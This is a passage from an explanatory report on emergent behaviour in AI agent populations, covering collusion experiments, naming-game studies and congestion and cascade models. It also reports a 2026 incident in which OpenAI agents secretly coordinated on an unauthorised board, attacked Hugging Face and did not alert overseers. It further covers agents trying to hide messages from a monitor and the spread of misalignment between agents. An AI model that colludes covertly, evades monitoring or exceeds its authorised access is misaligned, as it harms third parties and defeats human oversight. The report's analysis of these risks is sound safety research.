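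Warnings against collusion have had very different effects. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. At that price, close to cost, sellers earned almost nothing, so a firm would have little reason to give its agent this instruction. Huang and colleagues report that warnings were often insufficient when collusion still paid and the rules of the environment did not prevent it. Agents also need to be tested, because their answers about their intentions may not match their behaviour. GPT-4 responded to Fish and colleagues that it would not help sellers collude, even though GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in the researchers' experiments.

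Authorities can also restrict the information that makes coordination possible. The US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software, targeted the use of competitors' private data. The results from Keppo and colleagues only partly support this approach, because prices stayed 42% above the competitive level when one GPT-5-mini seller had less data.

If an authority monitors agents' messages, the agents might try to hide what they are communicating. Huang and colleagues instructed one GPT-4o mini agent to pass a secret number to another while a third agent blocked any message that seemed to contain numbers. The pair had ten rounds to develop a code and failed in all ten runs. GPT-4o mini is a weak model by current standards, so a stronger pair might succeed. Sellers may also not need a code, because they can already signal to one another through the prices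 they post in public.

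## How local rules produce global behaviour

When sellers keep prices high without exchanging messages, they create a market-wide pattern that is not in any seller's instructions. This pattern is emergent in the sense used so far, but people also use the word for stronger and weaker claims, each of which needs different evidence.

### What "emergent" can mean

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers systems made of many small parts, each of which changes from one moment to the next according to a rule. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rule and the outside conditions (such as the starting state), but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. The position of a clock's hands in a thousand hours is not weakly emergent, because arithmetic gives it without simulating the clock.

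Bedau means that the simulation is necessary in principle. Even a being with unlimited knowledge and enormous computing speed would have to go through the steps. Researchers who study AI agents can usually show only that nobody has found a shortcut, which is a weaker claim.

A strongly emergent property would influence a system's parts through causal powers that don't come from the interactions of those parts. Bedau calls this "uncomfortably like magic" and finds little evidence that science needs it. Nothing about populations of language-model agents suggests otherwise, since their behaviour follows from the models, the instructions, the random numbers that help select each word and any information they receive from outside.

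Surprise is a poor test of emergence, though some people use it as one, because it depends on the observer. The alliance over computing time that Huang and colleagues observed might astonish some people, but an economist could have foreseen it. A weakly emergent result also remains weakly emergent after someone has run the simulation and the result is no longer surprising.

Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that for a large-scale state to count as emergent, it must be compressible as well as predictable only by simulation. A state is compressible if it has a description shorter than a list of what every part is doing. If 1,000 agents all end up writing the same number, one sentence describes them all. If each writes a different random number, predicting the list might take a simulation, but the group has no pattern that would make a shorter description possible.

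### The Game of Life

Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. All the cells update at the same time.

In this example, three living cells form a horizontal row and every other cell is dead. The table gives the number of living neighbours for the middle cell and each of the eight cells around it, with the living cells in bold.

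| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **1** | **2** | **1** |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |

The two end cells have only one living neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells directly above and below it have three and come alive. The corner cells have two and cells outside the table have at most one, so they all stay dead. The horizontal row has become a vertical one. The next step turns it back by the same reasoning, so the pattern alternates forever. Its future isn't weakly emergent, because two steps are enough to work out all the rest.

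Another pattern of five cells, the glider, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. It travels across the grid although no cell moves and none of the rules is about movement. A third pattern, the R pentomino, also starts with five cells but changes irregularly for 1,103 steps, producing gliders along the way, before it settles. There is no known way to predict this without running the pattern.

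No procedure can determine for every pattern in Conway's Game of Life whether it will ever settle. This is because Life patterns can work as a general-purpose computer, and no procedure can determine for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. Similarly, the designer of a group of agents might know every rule exactly and may still be unable to foresee what the group will do.

### Three rules for a flock

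In computer animation, Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to avoid plotting the path of every bird in a flock by hand. Each simulated bird instead followed three rules, in this order of priority:

1. Avoid collisions with nearby birds.
2. Match the speed and direction of nearby birds.
3. Stay close to nearby birds.

Birds that started near one another soon formed a flock that moved in roughly one direction and turned together without a leader.

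In the flocking simulation, it is essential that each bird responds only to nearby birds. In an earlier version, each bird steered toward the centre of the entire flock, and widely scattered birds all converged on it at once. With the local rule, a flock can split to pass an obstacle, because a bird that still has neighbours isn't affected by the others turning away. Giving every agent a view of the whole group can therefore make the group behave worse.

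The priority of the rules matters too. Reynolds first averaged the turns the rules produced, but if one rule produced a sharp left turn and another a sharp right, the two nearly cancelled out and the bird could fly into a wall. Giving urgent rules priority solved this. Reynolds also had to give the birds a target to make the flock go somewhere specific, and still spent a lot of time on flocks that did not move as intended.

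Reynolds acknowledges that the simulation's success is hard to measure objectively. Viewers recognised the motion as flocking, so three local rules are enough to produce something that looks like a flock. This does not show that real birds use those rules.

### Mild preferences and a divided town

A group can also end up with an outcome that none of its members sought. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) placed 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order along a line to represent two groups of people living on a road. Each wanted at least half of its eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to be of its own kind. Any that was dissatisfied moved to the nearest place that met this demand.

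At first, 26 of the 70 were dissatisfied. As they moved, some of their old and new neighbours became dissatisfied and moved in turn. After two rounds everyone was content, but the line had separated into six solid blocks averaging about 12 members. On average, 81.5% of a resident's neighbours were now of the same kind, far more than the half each had demanded. Thirty residents had no neighbours of the other kind.

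Strict alternation of stars and zeros would also have satisfied almost everyone along the line, so the preferences did not require this much separation. The separation came from the way people moved, because each move left the old neighbourhood less mixed and made the new one more attractive to others of the same kind.

Schelling found much the same on a board of 208 squares. He placed 138 counters at random, some marked as zeros and others as stars, and moved those with fewer than half of their immediate neighbours matching them. Before any moves, the average share of matching neighbours was 53% for zeros and 46% for stars. Afterwards it was about 83% and 80%. Later versions of the model produce segregation even when residents want only about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves.

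Schelling's model leaves out organised discrimination and differences in income, and he did not claim that these mattered less in real cities. It shows that a segregated town is weak evidence of a strong desire for segregation. Likewise, if a population of AI agents splits into hostile camps, their instructions may contain only a slight preference for familiar partners.

### When one member changes everything

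In Schelling's model, similar starting arrangements led to similar amounts of segregation. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes groups that are almost identical but behave in opposite ways. Each member has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that member will.

Imagine 100 people in a square where a riot may start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

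If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The two crowds have 99 of their 100 people in common, and the average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Yet a newspaper might describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens who watched a troublemaker.

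For any distribution of thresholds, let *F*(*r*) be the share of the group whose threshold is at or below *r*, and let *r*(*t*) be the share that has acted by time *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied this to groups of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is slightly below 12.2, about six people end up acting. When it is slightly above, nearly everyone does.

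Chance alone can have the same effect. Suppose thresholds in a city are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of these crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. Another 14% or so contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so that person riots alone. About half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city's distribution exactly.

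Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out in *Threshold Models Revised* that a group more willing to act can do less than a reluctant one. If all 100 people have a threshold of 1, each will act once one other person has, so nobody goes first.

Copies of one AI model with the same instructions may resemble this last group, because their thresholds are likely to be close together. If every copy has a threshold of 10, nine agents acting for some other reason have no effect on the rest, but a tenth causes all of them to act. A test that measured only the average agent's response, or tried only small disturbances, would miss this sudden change. The threshold model assumes that thresholds stay fixed and that everyone can see how many others have acted, which may not be true of agents that reason about why the others are acting.

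### The naming game

Agents in the classic models follow a few fixed rules, while a language model can respond to almost any text. Researchers have used the naming game, a standard model of how a group comes to agree on a word, to test whether local interaction also produces shared behaviour among language models.

The simplest version of the naming game repeatedly pairs two agents at random, a speaker and a hearer. The speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer doesn't have that word, it adds the word to its own list. If the hearer already has it, both agents delete every other word. Suppose one agent knows only "ba" and another only "ku". After the first says "ba", the second knows both words. If the second then says "ku" to a third agent that already knows it, both keep only "ku". As these exchanges repeat across a population, all the agents end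 up using the same word, though no agent ever sees the whole group.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) adapted the game for groups of 24 agents running the same model. In each interaction, two random agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five interactions and had instructions to maximise its own points. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a population.

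The groups came to agree on a single letter with all four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama). Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

The 26-letter game is weak evidence that interaction produces agreement. The groups always settled on "A", which individual agents strongly preferred before interacting. Twenty-four copies that never interacted would have agreed almost as well. In the ten-letter game, which left out "A", the winning letter varied from run to run, so interaction must have helped select it.

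### A bias that a first choice doesn't reveal

Some letters won much more often than others, even when the agents seemed to have no preference. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. An agent running Llama 3.1 with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. Agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a success and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure.

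By the third interaction, the agents chose M 56.3% of the time. They reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next in 84.8% of cases. With the letters swapped, an agent with no preference would have chosen Q equally often, but the agents chose Q in only 45.1% of cases. Agents that met M more often then had more success with it, so M's lead grew until the group agreed.

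Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can be biased when its members are not. The members are unbiased when they have no memory, but even a single agent responds asymmetrically to certain histories. A tester could detect this asymmetry without running a group by giving one agent many possible histories. Most tests of bias are too narrow to detect it because they examine only a model's first answer.

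### How a minority overturns a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues waited until every agent in a group remembered only successes with one letter, then introduced agents that always used the other letter. If there were fewer than a certain number of these committed agents, they only caused mismatches, but if there were more, all the other agents adopted their letter.

The number of committed agents needed to change a group's letter depended on the model and on which letter the group was already using. A small minority could replace a letter that tended to lose in fresh games, but one that tended to win was much harder to replace. Across the models, the share needed ranged from 2%, or about one agent in 48, to 67%. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

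Experiments with people have put the tipping point at about 25%, but the range for language models is so wide that this figure is a poor predictor of their behaviour. The group behind the 2% result also had a shorter memory and a different time limit from the others, so the comparison between models isn't exact. Even so, one stubborn agent may be enough to change a whole group's habits, which matters if an attacker controls that agent.

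### Why a larger group can be more predictable

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, measured the effect of group size. It tested four models on 11 pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. The researchers extracted each model's probability of choosing either word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate large populations. Direct tests with the models gave similar results.

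Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that individual agents already had, sometimes created one where there was none, and sometimes reversed one. Given the words "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent tended to choose "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For "her" and "his", individual agents had nearly the same tendencies in all four models, yet groups running Qwen or Phi settled on "her" and groups running GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his".

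As populations grew, one word won more often. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% across four increasing population sizes. Above a threshold size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold was only two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but around 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

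The arithmetic behind Condorcet's jury theorem gives a rough idea of why. If each agent independently has a 52% chance of choosing M, then M has the majority in about 58% of groups of 25 but in almost every group of 10,000. A few lucky early matches can make the weaker word win in a small group, but in a large one luck averages out and the small asymmetries in the agents' reactions decide the result.

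For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replace the individual agents with an equation:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The first term counts agents whose memory changes from *k* to something else, and the double sum counts those whose memory becomes *k*. Agreement on a word is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. For most combinations of model and words, either only the stronger word is stable or both are. Where both are stable, a population that already used the weaker word could keep it, but one that starts with empty memories always ends up with the stronger word.

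This analysis is a partial shortcut of the kind Bedau's definition rules out. If only one word is stable and the population reaches agreement, a researcher can identify the winner without following every meeting. A large population's choice may then be less emergent in Bedau's sense than a small one's, even though neither choice is written into the agents' instructions.

It also means that designers can't safely extrapolate from small trials. Over many runs, groups of 24 agents may split fairly evenly between two habits, while groups of 10,000 copies of the same agents always adopt the same one. But large Llama populations often failed to settle on either "old" or "young", so size doesn't guarantee agreement. Each population consisted of a single model, so these results don't show how a mixture of models would behave.

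### Did the agents form the convention or recall it?

Language models' training data includes text about coordination games, and possibly about the naming game itself. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argues that the agents may therefore be reproducing a known result. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what the rules reminded them of. Most identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a choice that had worked. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that the simulation's code favours a word after a match, which would make some of the agreement trivial.

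In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) respond that favouring a successful word is a standard part of the naming game and explains only how two agents come to agree. Different pairs begin by agreeing on different words, so if every agent kept its first successful word, the group would never reach a consensus. When asked, the models also assumed they were playing against one opponent, which suggests they had not recognised that the experiment involved a population.

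They also point out that an agent that recognises a coordination game still doesn't know which letter to choose, because the reward is the same for every letter. Recognising the game also doesn't explain why a few committed agents can overturn a convention that everyone else has a reason to keep.

Barrie and Törnberg have the stronger argument about convergence alone. Agents can reach agreement with little more than a strategy of repeating a success and switching after a failure, and any model could have learned that strategy from its training text. The reply is stronger on the biases and the reversals, since no textbook would have taught Llama 3.1 agents to prefer M to Q after a particular series of mismatches. Training probably shaped those reactions, but that is different from the agents remembering and reproducing a group outcome. The experiments support the first explanation much better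 than the second.

Barrie and Törnberg note that people have a similar problem. Economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games, but nobody concludes that their agreement isn't real.

### Tests for a real convention

Asking a model whether it recognises a game doesn't show whether that recognition affects how it plays. Disguising the game is also inconclusive, because a model can recognise the structure without the usual names. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a new game, examining the model's internal workings, or measuring how well the model predicts the text of the prompt, since it should predict text it was trained on more easily. They consider the problem nearly impossible to solve without control over the training data.

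Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, avoid the question of what the agents know and test how the group behaves:

1. Do the agents become more alike in some respect?
2. If they can no longer reward or penalise one another, does the similarity disappear? Similarity that persists may still count if earlier interaction in the same group created it.
3. Do repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different outcomes?

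They count a pattern as a norm only if the answer to all three questions is yes. Animals that all drink from the only pool in a dry landscape fail the second, because each would drink there whatever the others did. High-frequency traders fail the third. They have spent heavily to cut a signal's round-trip time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13 and then 8.5. They do this because of one another, but competition pushes every such market toward the fastest speed possible.

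| Case | Agents become alike | Depends on interaction | Runs can end differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at the only pool | yes | no | not applicable |
| Traders competing on speed | yes | yes | no |
| Naming game, 24 agents and ten letters | yes | yes | yes, with a bias |
| Naming game above the size threshold | yes | yes | no |

By these tests, the same agents playing the same game can have a norm in a small population but not in a large one. This is odd, but defensible if a norm has to be partly arbitrary, like the side of the road people drive on. The large population's agreement is still a product of interaction, so failing the third test isn't evidence that the agents recalled the answer.

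The second test is the most useful for separating recall from interaction, and researchers can quantify it. Mutual information measures how much one agent's choice reveals about another's. If two agents each choose A half the time and always match, their mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. But two copies that never communicate would also reach 1 bit if they received the same prompts, half of which mentioned a Monday, and both chose A for those and B for the rest. To rule this out, a researcher has to force one agent to choose B and see whether the other's choice changes. The causal version of the measure, which Anagnou and Salge recommend when researchers can intervene, captures only the effect of one agent's choice on the other's.

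In a well-known conformity experiment, Zhu and colleagues showed language models the same wrong answer from several invented participants, and the models often abandoned their own correct answer to match it. Anagnou and Salge classify this as imitation of a human pattern, because the invented participants were just text and could not respond to the model or affect it. The same tendency could help create a real norm if the other participants were agents that could reward agreement.

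The naming game passes all three tests at moderate sizes, but the experimenters awarded points for matching. It therefore shows that language models can sustain a convention when they have an explicit reason to, but doesn't show which conventions they would form by themselves. Agents at work are rarely scored for agreeing with one another. Anagnou and Salge propose comparing games with explicit payoffs to similar ones that let the agents decide what matters, and comparing models before and after the training that turns them into assistants.

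They also suggest reconstructing a deployed system from its logs and rerunning it with some of the channels between agents cut. If a shared habit survives, the agents probably had it before they began interacting. Researchers would need to measure what the agents do, because an agent may apologise for breaking a norm and then break it again.

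## Failures that emerge in large agent populations

A population of agents can fail without forming any convention. Agents may overload a resource because each gains by requesting it more often (congestion), pass an error from one to another (a cascade), or make the same choice at the same time because they are so alike (synchrony). Each agent's behaviour can be harmless on its own, so testing a single agent reveals little about the risk.

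### Congestion

Suppose ten agents want the same server slot, which is worth 100 to whichever agent gets it. Each request costs the sender 1, and the server picks one request at random. If every agent sends one request, each has a 10% chance of winning and gains 10 − 1 = 9 on average. But if one agent sends 21 requests while the others send one each, it wins 70% of the time and gains 70 − 21 = 49 on average. The others then have a reason to send more too.

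Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who described it in 1980. If the prize is worth *V* and the agents send *X* requests in total, an agent that sends *x* of them expects to gain

*Vx*/*X* − *x*.

An agent gains from sending another request until *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² falls to 1. With *n* equal agents, this happens when each sends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*² requests. Together they send *V*(*n* − 1)/*n* requests, which uses up (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize's value, or half of it with two agents and 90% with ten. In the example, each of the ten agents sends 9 requests and expects a net gain of only 1, while its chance of winning is still 10%.

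*Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that the share of the prize used up doesn't depend on the prize's size. It doesn't depend on the price of a request either, because agents send a thousand times as many requests if each costs a thousandth as much. Both results assume that every request costs the same. If each extra request costs more than the last, the share can depend on the size of the prize.

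Requests between programs take almost no effort to send, so the model predicts enormous numbers of them. Anthropic observed this when it asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. Agents that had no other way to coordinate soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted without the excess requests, so it is unclear how much useful work the agents lost.

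A flood of requests can also slow or disable the system, which reduces the value of the prize. The contest model leaves out this effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an outage of this kind in July 2026, when sustained activity by agents made an internal software service unavailable, though the agents were not necessarily competing for places on it.

A limit of one request per agent would leave everyone's odds unchanged and save nearly all the effort. A fee can also work if the operator keeps the money, because the money, unlike wasted computing, isn't lost. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on a protocol, though it expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate. An agreement to send one request each would probably need enforcement, because an agent could still gain by sending 21.

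### Cascades

Suppose an agent misreads a deadline and passes the wrong date to *k* other agents. Each adopts it with probability *p* and passes it to *k* more. Every agent with the wrong date then creates *kp* new cases on average. If *kp* is below 1, the error eventually dies out, and the average number of agents that ever hold it, including the first, is

1 + *kp* + (*kp*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *kp*).

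With *k* = 3 and *p* = 0.3, *kp* is 0.9 and the error reaches ten agents on average. If *p* rises to 0.33, the average rises to 100. Above the threshold of *kp* = 1, an error can spread through the whole population, but with *k* = 3 and *p* = 0.4 it still dies out by chance about 56% of the time. A designer who ran a single test could therefore easily conclude that the system was safe.

The calculation assumes that agents respond independently and that no agent receives the same error twice. Copies of one model are unlikely to respond independently, because an error that convinces one copy will probably convince others. Suppose half of all errors convince no agents, and the other half convince each agent 60% of the time. The average *p* is still 0.3, but *kp* is 1.8 for the persuasive errors, and many of those will spread widely.

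*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how ideas spread when they come with an instruction to pass them on. A language model repeatedly rewrote the ideas, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one had instructions to promote a belief such as concern for whales or AI supremacy. Another agent counted as converted only if its own notes clearly advocated the belief.

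Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than benign ones. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Adoption was also low when the first agent could contact only one teammate, because that teammate seldom converted the others.

A second experiment passed ideas along a chain of up to ten meetings. Agents met in pairs and kept only their files afterwards. By the researchers' rough rule, an idea spreads if *kp* > 1, where *k* is the number of agents each carrier meets and *p* is the chance of passing the idea on at each meeting. Many ideas kept spreading but lost their content. One message about American dominance ended up as a remark about the type of computer the agents ran on. A message that spreads widely may therefore do less harm than its reach suggests.

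Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost immune, and Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the risk real but currently limited. They tested ideas selected for their ability to spread, which would normally exaggerate the danger. However, Anderson suggests that the weak results may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise in a real population. A warning might also do little against influence that neither agent notices. Anderson cites work by Weckbecker and colleagues on models that pass on dispositions through subtle associations in ordinary text. This kind of influence would be much harder to filter.

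### Synchrony

Agents can also make the same mistake without any contact. Two copies of a model differ only in their context and harness, so when these are similar, the copies tend to act alike even if they have many options. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them named a new code branch "mvp-game-loop". Two of the 30 agents picked at random would have had matching branch names at least 35% of the time.

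The tendency that leads agents to repeat a name, which is only a nuisance, can also narrow what a whole group tries. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When it asked a swarm to build impressive things, over half of the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could communicate, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. The jury calculation for majority votes relies on independent errors, so it does not hold when agents fail in similar ways.

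Synchrony can overload a system even when average demand is well within its capacity. Suppose 30 agents each have a 30% chance of trying to use a service that can handle 15 at once, so that average demand is nine. If the agents decide independently, more than 15 try to use it less than 1% of the time. If they always decide alike, average demand is still nine, but all 30 try to use it 30% of the time and overload it.

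Agents don't have to be identical for this to matter. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the standard deviation of the number that turn up is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)),

where *n* is now the number of agents and *p* the chance that each uses the service. With 30 agents, this is 2.5 if they are independent and 5.0 if the correlation is only 0.1. The effect grows with the population, so a correlation too small to notice in a pair of agents can dominate the behaviour of thousands.

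Anthropic's agents also acted in sync in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. This is weaker evidence of synchrony than the branch names, because the rules of a game can lead different players to defect in the same round. For example, they may all defect in the last round if they know it is the last.

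Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and run on different models. But agents with different histories may still meet the same trigger. Anderson describes how something in a shared environment, such as a file in a codebase that thousands of agents read, could cause all of them to misbehave. This might look like a cascade, but cutting the channels between agents wouldn't stop it. The remedy would be to remove the trigger, or to use different models so that not every agent reacts to it.

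### The flash crash of 2010

Variety doesn't prevent every failure of this kind. Many of the traders in the US stock market on 6 May 2010 were simple programs, written by different firms with different rules. Share prices still collapsed and then recovered much of the loss in about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones index fell by as much as 998.5 points, or about 9%.

The official account comes from two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a large trader used a program to sell E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. The whole order was for 75,000 contracts, worth more than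 $4 billion (Chilton, 2010, *Crash Cart*).

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and then sold them, often to one another. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* explains that this extra trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. As a simplification, suppose each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading in the next minute. The program then sells another 0.09*m* contracts. Its selling can accelerate without any program malfunctioning, and does so if 0.09*m* is above 1, or *m* is above about 11, the same kind of threshold as in a cascade.

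Experts disagree about how much of the crash this loop explains. Chilton, who was a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit", because bad economic news from Europe had already unsettled the market and buyers were becoming scarce. Kyle argues that high-frequency traders held too few contracts to have caused or prevented the crash. Their buying slowed the fall at first, and their selling then made it worse. Other explanations include faulty trading systems and deliberate manipulation. The loop is good evidence that individually reasonable rules can cause harm together, but not that these rules would have caused a crash on a calm day.

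### An unplanned organisation

Language-model agents can communicate and act together, as well as react to one another's trades. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

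The agents divided up the work without being told to. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. The recipients often passed parts of their work to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. Agents used commands such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting one another, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. But agents also duplicated work, ignored requests to pause and sometimes came into conflict.

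Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left, and others objected to particular tactics. But according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

### Emergence, shared training or both?

No agent's instructions described this organisation, so it meets this report's weaker test of emergence. However, OpenAI trains models to delegate work and exchange messages on shared tasks, and believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation of that training. Such communication also became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model behind most of the activity.

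The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Many similar agents had therefore got stuck in the same way at about the same time, which is synchrony, and the board then gave them a reason to work together.

While repairing the July outage, OpenAI cleared an earlier message board without understanding its significance. Within days the agents had created another, which suggests that the behaviour wasn't a fluke. The tendency may not be specific to OpenAI. Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute saw instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinate across separate test runs, though Anthropic probably trains its models in ways similar to OpenAI's. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that agents also developed their own means of communication in a separate incident in mid-June, and expects such groups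 to form more often as models improve.

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents formed a tribe rather than a swarm. In a swarm, such as a flock of birds, each member reacts only to its neighbours. Morris points out that these agents shared norms, made sacrifices for the group and created lasting institutions, including identity badges to expose impersonators. "Tribe" describes the group well, since many agents read the same board and took orders from a few coordinators. But Morris's claim that the agents followed the same steps as human cultural evolution is harder to support. Their training text was full of managers, vetoes and identity checks, so they could borrow these institutions without inventing them.

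The most likely explanation is that training made the agents willing to communicate and defer, while their interactions determined who led, what the group worked on and how far it went. Training alone didn't determine the outcome, since OpenAI later found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on the same test with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. To separate the causes properly, researchers would need to run the same model with and without a way to communicate, and compare it with a model that had no multi-agent training.

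### Does misaligned behaviour spread?

Some agents in the incident evidently influenced others. One had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but continued after another posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others justified taking part by noting that their peers were doing it. Of 533 agents that were active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

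That 90% figure overstates how persuasive the group would be to an ordinary agent. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board, and those that did had usually found it while looking for a way to cheat. Anderson points out that such agents may have been unusually receptive because the group helped justify what they were already doing. They also had the same motive, so some might have joined an attack without encouragement.

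Controlled experiments give some further evidence that misalignment can spread between agents. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents with default instructions became more antisocial after playing social dilemma games with other models, and that repeating their instructions often made this worse. This seems to conflict with the near-immunity that Papadopoulos and colleagues achieved by warning agents, but their warning named a specific threat, whereas repeated instructions only restate the agent's general role.

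*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Agents had their own leanings but also moved toward the perceived majority view. Populations that started evenly divided over gender self-identification consistently came to support it. When about nine in ten agents started out opposed, nearly every population stayed opposed, which the paper classifies as misaligned. A small number of adversarial agents could also push a population past a tipping point, and the change lasted after they stopped. A bad consensus can therefore sustain itself, but in these tests it required a strong initial majority or deliberate manipulation.

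### Do surviving groups grow more ambitious?

Anderson argues that groups of misaligned agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it has more reason to recruit others. Within a group, agents that acquire ambitious goals will try harder to spread them. When people or chance events break up groups, those with the most persistent goals are the most likely to survive.

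The incident supports the first step, since agents mostly looked for help after getting stuck. The evidence for the second step is mixed. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group, so their methods became more ambitious. But the group's purpose remained modest, since, as Anderson acknowledges, its members were still trying to pass a test after days of work and an attack on another company.

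The third step depends on whether ambition helps a group survive. Suppose 10 of 100 groups are ambitious, and each clear-out removes 50% of the modest groups but only 20% of the ambitious ones. After five clear-outs, about three of each remain, so the ambitious share rises from 10% to 54%. But ambitious groups may also be easier to notice. If each clear-out removes 70% of them instead, they almost disappear. The rebuilt message board shows that a group can be persistent, but persistence doesn't require an ambitious goal.

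Selection also requires traits to carry over from one group to the next. Training could carry them over, because rewarding agents that succeed through unauthorised cooperation makes later versions more likely to cooperate that way. OpenAI's finding that unauthorised communication increased during training is consistent with this. Anderson adds that reports of the incident will probably enter future training data, though he doesn't expect a large effect.

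## Why reducing one risk can increase another

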